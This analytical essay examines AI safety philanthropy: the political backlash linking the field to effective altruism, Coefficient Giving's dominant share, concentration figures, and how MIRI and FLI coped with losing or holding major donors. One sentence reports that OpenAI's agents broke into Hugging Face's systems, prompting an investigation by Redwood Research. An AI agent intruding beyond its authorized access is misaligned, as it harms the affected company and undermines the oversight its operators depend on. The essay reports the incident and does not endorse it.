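Despite the scandal and the funding charge, many politicians did not shun AI safety, including Republicans, who had the most reason to. Two years after Bordelon's report, the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and the Senate added it to its annual defence bill. His office would not say whether its fellow had helped with it. The bill suggests that the field had allies, but it doesn't show that the field was in control, because limits on chip exports also appeal to people who worry about China and have no interest in effective altruism.

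In spring 2026 the White House moved towards the field's position. Trump said he had discussed "guardrails" with China's president, Xi Jinping, and his staff began work on an order about oversight of the most advanced models, according to the Center for AI Safety. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking the government to vet every AI model before release, which is at least as strict as the licensing that critics had attributed to Moskovitz's network. The order, issued in June, asked only for a voluntary arrangement. According to the center's newsletter, The New York Times attributed the change of mood to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could speed up complex cyberattacks. Officials were reacting to the model's capabilities, and the field's reputation seems to have neither helped nor hurt much.

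The old charge returned in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Trump called such fears a hoax. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks agreed and suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) notes that effective altruism became a target for the administration's leading voices that week. Bankman-Fried had been out of business for nearly four years, but the conservative site HotAir ran a column headed *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026).

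The timing suggests that opponents used the scandal because AI safety was gaining support. They had little reason to attack it when few voters cared. Critics quoted by Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The attacks did not settle the president's position for long. In early November, Reuters reported him saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

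The association still hurts the field's reputation each time one of its members issues a warning. Coxon gave up a job at a leading AI company to warn that the technology might kill everyone, and the president's adviser suggested in response that somebody had arranged it.

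## Dependence on the donors who stayed

Critics complained in 2023 that Moskovitz's money had too much influence on AI policy, and he and Tuna have since given the field much more. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, which distributes mainly their money, gave $409 million to AI safety and related work. That was about 72% of what the main grantmakers gave that year, according to figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund AI safety projects.

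### After FTX

Tallinn gave much more after FTX failed. His money goes mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a group of evaluators to recommend grants. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $18 million in grants for 2022 and $42 million for 2023. This $24 million increase was more than half of what the Future Fund had been giving or promising AI safety each year, although some of the increase went to work on other dangers.

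Moskovitz and Tuna had more to give. Their giving totals more than $4 billion, according to Forbes, as summarised in Good Ventures' *In the News*. The largest part went to global health, but they have increased their AI safety grants.

The loss of the earlier patrons explains only a small part of today's dependence. If the Future Fund had survived and kept giving AI safety about $42 million a year, Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 would have been 67% instead of 72%. If Bankman-Fried had reached the $1 billion a year he once talked about, and had still put 15% of it into AI, Coefficient's share would have been 57%. Moskovitz and Tuna dominate mainly because they gave so much, and giving less would hardly have helped the field.

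FTX's collapse changed how Moskovitz saw his own position. He wrote in 2024 that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and that once it was gone he became fixated on the lack of other donors. He had not thought two big funders were enough, but he had expected more to follow.

### The 2024 withdrawal

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas and, by default, enter no new ones. The areas made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures said that rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, that the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and that it hoped other donors would step in.

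Good Ventures did not name the areas. Readers pieced together a partial list in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a post by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy. The list included the welfare of wild animals, insects and farmed shrimp, and research on "digital minds", meaning whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Some readers thought this research was also useful for safety. One suggested offering AI systems payment for revealing that their goals conflict with ours, which would only work if researchers knew what would motivate the systems.

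Many readers assumed that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation, but he replied that this explanation was too narrow. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence were more limited than money, and that every grant used some of them because people held him responsible for it. In 2019, for example, he and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. People in the city blamed Moskovitz, even though the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin.

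He was willing to accept that for work he believed in. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. He thought research on digital minds was worthwhile, but feared it would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He also objected to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, because he thought they too readily welcomed people with fringe opinions. He did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

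Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, was Moskovitz's most persistent critic. Lightcone could apparently no longer get a grant from Good Ventures, even though it worked on AI safety, which was still one of Good Ventures' priorities. This looked to Habryka like a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and he thought it would discourage people from following an argument wherever it led. Moskovitz answered that he could not know every grantee, so he had to use "broad strokes". He would rather lose some valuable projects than remain responsible for that community.

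Habryka also argued that the strange ideas Good Ventures was dropping had attracted other donors, including Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb. Moskovitz found this hard to believe. Some evidence supports Habryka's view, since most of the larger donors MIRI surveyed in 2013 had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts. But those donors had already accepted the ideas, and the survey could not count people the ideas had put off.

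### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone before the announcement. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* (2023) describes two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Most of the money was for LessWrong and exploratory new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Lightcone then turned to individual donors for replacement funding. The page for *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million.

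Digital minds research had two other possible funders. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on AI welfare, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, set up a private fund for the subject. Longview has not published how much that fund gives, so it is hard to tell whether researchers replaced the funding they had lost.

On 1 October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed its decision. Berger wrote that it would again consider grants for digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and some research on humanity's long-term future. He did not think this was a large change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors who could pay for what Good Ventures would not.

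In 2026 Moskovitz gave money through two channels close to the people he had broken with. He put $29.03 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. He also committed about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka announced that July, and planned to double this over the first year if it went well. The platform's evaluators include Habryka, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lightcone's usual platform fee is 3%, so Lightcone itself would get at most about $150,000 of the first $5 million.

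The withdrawal was smaller and less permanent than many people feared. But a funding gap of more than a year can still force a grantee with six months' money to close, even if the donor later reconsiders.

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund lists thirteen grantmakers. The largest grantmaker's share is a simple measure of concentration, but a share of 50% could mean two equal funders or one large funder and fifty tiny ones. The sum of the squared shares, with each share written as a fraction, takes account of every funder. It is 1 for a single funder, 0.5 for two equal funders, and 0.25 for four. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated.

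| Funder | 2025 | Share | Share squared | Expected 2026 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72.2% | 0.522 | $1,000m | 54.0% | 0.292 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | 0 | $250m | 13.5% | 0.018 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 10.6% | 0.011 | $200m | 10.8% | 0.012 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6.2% | 0.004 | $64m | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5.3% | 0.003 | $100m | 5.4% | 0.003 |
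| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | – | $100m | 5.4% | 0.003 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | 0 | $45m | 2.4% | 0.001 |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | 5.7% | 0.001 | $93m | 5.0% | 0.001 |
| Total | $566m | 100% | 0.54 | $1,852m | 100% | 0.33 |

By this measure, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equally sized funders in 2025 and should have about three in 2026. Concentration is falling because the other funders expect to give more than five times as much as in 2025, while Coefficient expects to give about two and a half times as much. But Coefficient's planned increase of $591 million is more than all the listed funders combined gave in 2025.

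Many of these numbers are rough. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without that fund its share in 2025 would be 67%. Its $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks. If a quarter of that money went to dangers such as pandemics, Coefficient's share would be 47%. But its public database leaves out some AI grants, including one of $160 million to a group called Resolution, so the estimates could be too low as well as too high.

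The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is another estimate. If none of it arrived in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the sum of squares 0.42, so much of the apparent improvement depends on a single new funder. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and was already making grants that year. It covers only grantmakers, so it leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own research.

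Some of Coefficient's money also flows through BlueDot Impact, a smaller funder that makes quick grants to people moving into AI safety. Coefficient provided $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. In September 2026 Coefficient also handed its programme for career changers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Someone whom Coefficient rejects can get a second opinion from BlueDot, but part of the money still comes from Coefficient.

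### Counting fortunes instead of funds

Funding is slightly more concentrated when counted by source of wealth. Adding Moskovitz's money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons to Coefficient's $1 billion gives about $1,034 million for 2026, or 56% of the total. The sum of squared shares rises from 0.33 to about 0.35. These figures assume that all of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, which is nearly true, and that the $1 billion does not already include his other gifts. Tallinn's $34.1 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $10 million for Lightcone Commons make up 2.4% of the total.

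The recount matters more for small groups, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been one of the few sizeable alternatives to Coefficient. Tallinn was the only funder in its 2025 round, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund recommended $34.33 million that year and $63.13 million in 2026. The amount from Tallinn hardly changed, so all the growth came from Moskovitz, who supplies 46% of the 2026 round.

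The evaluators still choose grants separately from Coefficient's staff, so they may approve a project that Coefficient has misjudged. But this independence does not protect grantees if Moskovitz loses his money or stops giving, and a donor can still overrule the evaluators. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant from a researcher because of his public statements, which it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". It said that its donors would not pay the rest.

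### When nobody can replace a funder

Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. The only buyer of a farmer's milk can set the price, and the only funder of a research topic can decide which projects exist. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, argued in 2026 that Coefficient has this sort of power over many of its grantees. His test is whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the first one left. Most of Coefficient's larger grantees probably have no such alternative. To cover Coefficient's grants in 2025, all the other funders on Manifund's list would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did.

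An individual group's exposure can be calculated as it was for FTX's grantees. Suppose a group has budgeted for 18 months and gets 72% of its money from one funder, the same as Coefficient's share of the 2025 total. If that funder leaves before paying, the group has money for five months.

A director in this position has good reason to avoid annoying the funder. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. In the 2024 discussion, Habryka described people becoming afraid to speak or work on certain subjects. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had "a chilling effect", though he had not intended one. Nobody can count the projects people quietly dropped. Some of the caution may also be useful, since a good funder will sometimes spot a bad plan.

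A dominant funder's limits also restrict the rest of the field. Until October 2025, more than eight months into Trump's second term, Good Ventures would consider only a limited range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democrats, so his reluctance is easy to understand. The field still had some Republican allies, including offices that hosted Horizon fellows, but groups trying to win over more Republicans had few other funders to ask. If the field had had several large funders with different politics, one person's reluctance would have mattered much less.

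Some evidence also suggests that good projects go unfunded. Coefficient has said it can typically recommend outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the weakest AI safety grants Good Ventures is willing to make. Coefficient wants to attract those donors, so it has an incentive to be optimistic. But if the estimate is roughly right, Good Ventures is passing over projects better than some it funds, probably for reasons like those Moskovitz gave in 2024.

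All these grantees depend on the health, wealth and reputation of one couple. Bankman-Fried's failure did limited damage because he supplied a fairly small part of the field's money. A similar failure by Moskovitz would do far more damage. Nothing suggests that he is dishonest, but he could lose money, become ill, or change his mind as Thiel did.

Habryka blames Open Philanthropy for some of this dependence. In about 2023 he asked it to help fund Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to make giving easier for new donors. He says it refused after six months of delays, without asking how much he needed. Another reader thought it was natural for Tallinn to pay, since he already wanted to use the programme. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time the field had lost. Lightspeed was at least a working alternative, organising $9.62 million in grants in 2023.

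### Would several large funders be better?

Lewars would rather have two organisations of Coefficient's present size than one twice as big. A second large funder could support projects the first had misjudged and keep grantees going if the first had to stop. He also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its grants in a year, so a huge new sum given to one organisation might sit unused. He runs an advisory firm and a small fund, both of which would benefit if donors spread their money around, and he tells readers to discount his advice accordingly.

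The main objection to his proposal is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. With five funders, the project has a 41% chance of getting money. With fifteen, the chance is 79%, though that is slightly more funders than Lewars expects there to be.

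By the same arithmetic, a good project is more likely to get money when there are more funders. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, five funders deciding independently would all reject it only about 0.2% of the time. In practice both effects are weaker, because funders hire similar people, read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes. Having more funders is therefore an advantage when the worst result is wasted money, but it is dangerous when a project could do serious harm.

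AI safety has projects of both kinds. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and a clumsy political campaign can turn people against the whole field. One reader of Berger's post thought that FTX had done this sort of damage even before the fraud came out, by quickly funding projects that looked bad. The Future Fund was the kind of funder Lewars recommends, a second large one with its own judgement.

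Lewars replies that a few professional funders could consult each other before acting, whereas a lone funder has nobody to talk it out of a mistake. Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI supports his point. It made the grant when there were few other large AI safety funders, and Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more commercial. Consultation also has a drawback, because funders who always defer to the majority will all reject the same good projects. It would make most sense for funders to consult each other about grants that could do harm and to act alone on the rest.

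Lewars is probably right, as long as the number of funders stays small. Most AI safety grants pay for research, training and salaries, and the usual risk is that they produce nothing useful. Coefficient could also keep giving as much as it does now, because his argument only requires some of the new donors to set up or support something else.

Making new donors' grants independent of Moskovitz may be difficult. Berger's organisation has tried to attract more donors, and Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave its board or dilute his vote. Habryka doubted that this would make a new donor's grants independent, because he thought critics would still hold Moskovitz responsible for them and the staff would keep Moskovitz's wishes in mind. Another reader was more hopeful, because many organisations begin with one funder and later build a separate reputation, though this takes years.

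### New money from AI companies

People at AI companies have made enough money to end the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. It matches some employees' donations by up to three to one. If AI safety received 1% of the founders' pledge, it would get $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient plans to spend on all catastrophic risks in 2026.

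Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier estimated at least $37 billion. Both figures are projections for all causes combined, with no estimate of AI safety's share.

Very little of this money has arrived. The founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic has at least recorded some of the giving in its accounts, as a non-cash expense for its matching programme (Weinberg, *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*). OpenAI's early donors left most of their pledge unpaid, so grantees would be unwise to hire staff based on pledges.

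The donors may also prefer other causes. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), but the movement supports global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that one early $40 million gift from AI workers went to improving the lives of farm animals.

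The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is further along in its grantmaking. By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models as well as protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. As of 1 November, Manifund could find no published list of those grants and no way for AI safety groups to apply.

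Good Ventures is already spending faster. In November 2026, it and Coefficient committed another $3.5 billion to global health charities for 2027 and 2028, reasoning that Good Ventures and other donors would probably have more to give in the coming years (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). If they apply the same reasoning to AI safety and the other donors do not appear, the field's main funder will have less left to fill the gap.

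### Fortunes that rise and fall together

Most of the new donors hold the same kind of shares, so they would protect the field less than an equal number of donors with different holdings. When Anthropic's share price fell on its second day of trading, the founders' pledge lost about $11 billion in value, six times what Manifund's thirteen funders together expect to give in 2026.

A larger fall in AI shares would hit the donors who stayed at the same time as the founders, their employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is now worth billions. Even with a dozen large funders, the field could lose most of its money in a single month.

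This link has one advantage. If AI companies' share prices fell because progress had slowed, there might be less danger to work on, and if progress sped up, donors would have more to spend when the need was greatest. But share prices also fall for other reasons, such as high interest rates, a price war or a serious accident, and after an accident the field would badly need money while its donors were losing it.

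Donors with shares in an AI company also have a reason to avoid funding its critics. Stan warns that the money for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. The article's main example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coefficient is not an AI company, so Redwood is a fairly mild case. MIRI would be a much harder one, because if it persuaded governments to halt work on the most advanced AI, the shares of any donor from Anthropic would probably lose much of their value.

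Donors who own shares in an AI company sometimes still criticize it. Moskovitz said on the day Anthropic listed that it "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot easily check who benefits from the shares or whether that affects any grants.

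In October 2026 Coefficient adopted a cleaner rule for new investments. By default, it and Good Ventures will give their equity in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient can then fund work on AI policy without gaining or losing from what the policy does to those companies. Anthropic's founders would still have a reason to avoid funding its critics even if they gave away all their shares, because they run the company.

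## Other sources of money and safeguards against losing a donor

AI safety groups can depend less on a few rich people by finding other sources of money, or by accepting gifts on terms that limit the damage when a donor leaves. MIRI has tried both. It lost Thiel as a donor around 2015, and its tax filings since 2010 cover its income before and after.

### MIRI's income after Thiel

The sums in the first three columns of figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects the filings.

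| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | Large gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76m | $0.64m | $0.44m | Thiel, $250,000 in the year to February 2011 |
| 2013 | $1.33m | $0.70m | $1.78m | McCaleb; Thiel's last dated match opens |
| 2014 | $1.24m | $0.95m | $2.19m | Thiel's match closes in January |
| 2015 | $1.58m | $1.65m | $2.26m | Last year of Thiel's support, amount unknown |
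| 2016 | $2.28m | $1.76m | $3.10m | |
| 2017 | $5.85m | $2.12m | $7.65m | Open Philanthropy awards $3.75m |
| 2020 | $7.63m | $7.72m | $9.56m | Open Philanthropy awards about $7.7m |
| 2021 | $25.77m | $6.81m | $29.61m | Two cryptocurrency gifts, $20m together |
| 2022 | $1.60m | $5.33m | $23.76m | |
| 2023 | $1.20m | $6.88m | $19.66m | |
| 2024 | $0.60m | $6.51m | $15.24m | |

Contributions to MIRI fell by 7% in 2014, rose by 28% in 2015, and by 2017 were more than four times their 2013 level. The yearly figures are a little uneven because MIRI did not always record a grant in the year it was awarded. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, for example, was slightly larger than the total contributions MIRI recorded that year. All of Thiel's gifts to MIRI add up to less than 3% of the $61.6 million it received from 2010 to 2024.

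Thiel also left at a good time for MIRI. At the end of 2014, its net assets could cover about 16 months of spending at its 2015 rate. Four years earlier, they could cover less than six months, and Thiel's $250,000 equalled a third of a year's contributions. MIRI had other large donors even then. Tallinn and another supporter, Edwin Evans, offered that winter to match up to $125,000 in donations, according to Timelines. But if Thiel had left then, their money would have replaced only half of his gift, and MIRI would probably have had to cut staff.

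### Small donors and cryptocurrency holders

Small donors could have sustained MIRI at its 2013 size, but not its 2020 size. The 263 donors to its summer 2015 fundraiser gave enough to cover 38% of that year's spending. Ten years later, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), which would cover just over three months at its 2024 rate of spending. About 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more, so not all were very small donors.

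MIRI's fundraiser was its first in six years, and 195 of its 350 donors were new, which suggests that an organisation can keep finding small donors. But 71% of their money arrived on or after 25 December, so nobody budgeting in early December could have known how much to expect. MIRI missed its $6 million target even with a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Then Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The 350 donors supplied 11% of the $16.3 million from all these sources, and Moskovitz supplied 61%.

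Cryptocurrency holders did much more to replace Thiel. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced $15.6 million from an anonymous investor and $4.4 million from Buterin. Those two gifts made up more than three quarters of MIRI's contributions that year. Including the same two donors' earlier gifts and McCaleb's, cryptocurrency accounts for more than a third of everything MIRI received from 2010 to 2024.

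Cryptocurrency donors tend to give when prices are high. MIRI thought that a weak market in late 2025 might have reduced its fundraising. Contributions to MIRI in 2022, after prices had fallen, were 6% of their 2021 level, though the market does not explain the whole drop because MIRI was not asking for money at the time. Still, an organisation with ten cryptocurrency donors could lose most of them in the same year.

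### Universities and governments

Universities gave early safety researchers a place to work but little funding, so technical work there relied largely on Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Many of the academics who applied for that money in 2015 would presumably have taken public funding if it had been available.

Some governments now fund AI safety research. In summer 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called that sum a meaningful addition to the field's funding. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*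 (2026).

A project could apply for up to £1 million, as much as the Oxford and Cambridge centres shared from Musk's gift in 2015. The UK government also announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits, since many academics cannot afford to run large experiments. A separate public scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

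The Alignment Project's £27 million (roughly $36 million) is about twenty times what the whole field spent in 2014. A public fund of this size would have transformed AI safety then, but it is only about 6% of what the main grantmakers gave in 2025.

The money is not all public. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth, and the UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic, Microsoft, several philanthropic funds, and Canadian and Australian government bodies among the other backers. Public programmes can stop too. In February the government said a second round would open, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

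Governments also limit what they will fund. An alignment fund can support a mathematician or a computer scientist, but few governments would pay for a charity's campaign to halt AI development, such as the one MIRI now runs. Public money could have replaced much of Musk's funding for academic research, but probably not the donations behind MIRI's recent work.

### How seven safeguards would have worked

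The table compares seven safeguards by how much each helped, or could have helped, when the three patrons were lost.

| Safeguard | Thiel and MIRI | Musk and OpenAI | FTX and its grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Helped | Bought time | Helped if the money came from other donors |
| Money paid up front | Small help | Would have removed his threat to stop paying | More money for the estate to reclaim |
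| Binding pledges | Almost nothing to enforce | Might have brought in much more | Weak against a bankrupt donor |
| Limits on a donor's control | No effect | Kept him from taking over, but he left | Could have reduced conflicts of interest |
| Checks on the source of wealth | No effect | No effect | Could have led grantees to refuse |
| Several funders | Helped | Too little for OpenAI's plans | Helped |
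| Endowment | Would have needed about $5 million | Would have needed about $400 million | Safe only if FTX had not paid for it |

If an organisation spends 5% of its endowment each year, replacing Thiel's $250,000 a year would take an endowment of $5 million, three times what he gave MIRI in total. Replacing Musk's $20 million a year would take one of $400 million, more than ten times what he gave OpenAI.

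**Reserves** help an organisation whatever a donor's reason for leaving, and they also let it change direction. From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million and received only $3.4 million in contributions. Gifts from 2020 and 2021 made this possible, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). While spending those gifts, MIRI turned from technical research to public warnings, which might have driven away donors who preferred the research.

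Money held in reserve pays for no work in the meantime, and someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has good reason to spend it now. Donors may also see little need to help an organisation that already has enough money for several years.

**Money paid up front.** The anonymous donor of 2021 gave MIRI the whole gift at once, in tokens, but limited how fast MIRI could spend it. MIRI could use $2.5 million in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. The donor could not back out later, and because MIRI sold the tokens, later falls in their price did not affect the gift.

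Paying a grant in instalments protects the donor rather than the recipient. The donor can stop funding a failing project, but can also threaten to withhold the next payment, as Musk did with OpenAI in September 2017. On a smaller scale, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a researcher's grant in October 2026. According to Manifund, the researcher had already received an earlier, quicker grant, so the fund could withhold only what it had not yet paid.

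If FTX had paid its grants early, its grantees would have avoided unpaid instalments, but more of their money would have been at risk of clawback.

**Binding pledges.** A legally enforceable pledge protects against a donor who changes their mind. OpenAI's founding donors left $867 million of their announced $1 billion unpaid, and with signed contracts OpenAI could have sued for it. But few people would legally commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a new laboratory, so the donors would probably have pledged much less. A charity that sues one donor may also frighten off others. A contract with FTX would only have given a grantee a claim against a bankrupt company, and the estate could perhaps have disputed that claim.

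**Limits on a donor's control.** Tallinn has given money to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and is one of its five directors, bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. FLI says that Buterin, its largest donor, has no say in its decisions. Such limits stop a donor from steering an organisation, but they give a donor who wants to steer it a reason to leave. Brockman and Sutskever resisted Musk's terms for control in 2017, and OpenAI lost his quarterly gifts. They thought losing the gifts was better than giving one man control of such a powerful technology, and they were right if the danger was as they described it.

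**Checks on the source of wealth.** This is the only one of the seven safeguards that could have kept grantees out of the FTX scandal altogether, though they would have had to give up the money. Small charities were unlikely to uncover a fraud that professional investors had missed, but they could have asked whether FTX had independent directors and reliable accounts. Our World in Data's trustees turned down $7.5 million after making their own checks. Checks help only if the charity acts on what it learns. Habryka knew of Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty but still took the grants.

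Having more than one funder helped the Alignment Research Center return its FTX grant without closing. The main drawback is the staff time needed for each funder's applications and reports. One funder's money can also depend on another's. According to Manifund, Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that others gave another $10 million. A match like this attracts donors, but if they give too little, the grantees can lose the matching money as well.

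### Buterin's endowment

Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI was the largest any early patron made to an AI safety organisation, and it came from money he had not expected to have. The creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had sent him a huge number of tokens without asking, so they could advertise that he owned half the supply. His holding was soon worth more than $1 billion on paper.

Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, describes how Buterin rushed to sell his shiba inu tokens before the price collapsed. To do so, he had to phone his stepmother in Canada to have her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, which he added to another number in his backpack. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the remaining tokens between FLI and CryptoRelief, which paid for medical infrastructure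 in India and helped fund Buterin's research initiative.

FLI reported $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, according to ProPublica. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reported that about $4 million of that came from Musk's foundation. The rest is very close to the $665.8 million that InfluenceWatch lists for Buterin's gift. FLI also recorded a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets. If the whole loss came from Buterin's tokens, they brought in about $542 million, which is close to his estimate of roughly $500 million and at least twenty times what he had expected.

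An endowment removes the risk that a donor will leave, but its investments can lose money. After the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sold the tokens, it had to invest the proceeds. Its *2023 financial statement* records investment losses of $150.8 million in 2022, which was 28% of what FLI had at the start of the year and more than twice what MIRI raised from 2010 to 2024.

FLI also gave $372.7 million to other charities that year, and by the end of 2023 it had only $1.2 million in net assets, which makes it look much poorer than it was. A separate charity that supports the related Future of Life Foundation went from nothing to $147.7 million in assets during 2022, according to Siviq, a site that presents tax filings. Some of FLI's grant money probably went there.

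FLI still seems to rely mostly on this money. It reports that in 2024 it spent $17.4 million and received $85,000 from individual and new donors, enough to cover less than two days of spending. Its *Audited Financial Statements* show that it received another $21 million in the form of investments, probably from its endowment.

An organisation that wants an endowment to last forever can spend only about what the endowment earns. At a 5% annual return, the original $500 million would have supported spending of $25 million a year. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million that went to other charities, and covered the shortfall from its endowment. If the $147.7 million had been all it had left, it would have lasted just over three years at that rate. FLI may well have more elsewhere, but it is treating the gift more like a large reserve than a permanent source of income.

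That money has made FLI unusually independent. It can refuse donations from AI companies and governments, and it can risk openly offending a patron, which few groups that depend on grants renewed each year could do. In July 2026 it gave Musk's xAI an F for safety, although Musk had paid for FLI's first grants.

The gift made FLI independent of Buterin too. In March 2026, after raising his concerns privately several times, he complained publicly that FLI had turned to cultural and political campaigns. He said this was very different from the broad plan it had shown him, which also covered biotechnology, nuclear weapons and peace. By his account, FLI answered that artificial general intelligence was advancing quickly and that FLI had to counter the AI companies' lobbying budgets.

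Buterin also thought FLI's approach could fail to achieve its goals. FLI wanted AI models, and machines that make biological materials, to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around such restrictions. He feared that governments would then ban openly available AI and help one supposedly trustworthy company dominate everyone else. Governments also tend to exempt their security agencies from such rules, though those agencies may be a source of the danger. His concern resembles Thiel's argument about world government, but Buterin still wants to reduce the risks from AI and praised FLI's recent work against concentrated power.

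Malwa's headline makes the political budget sound larger than it was. About half of the $1 billion went to CryptoRelief, and FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025. The smaller figure doesn't answer Buterin's objection, since a campaign can do harm on a modest budget. But because his gift was unconditional, he can only argue with FLI or give his next donation to someone else. If FLI had needed a new donation from him every year, it might have lost his funding, much as MIRI lost Thiel's.

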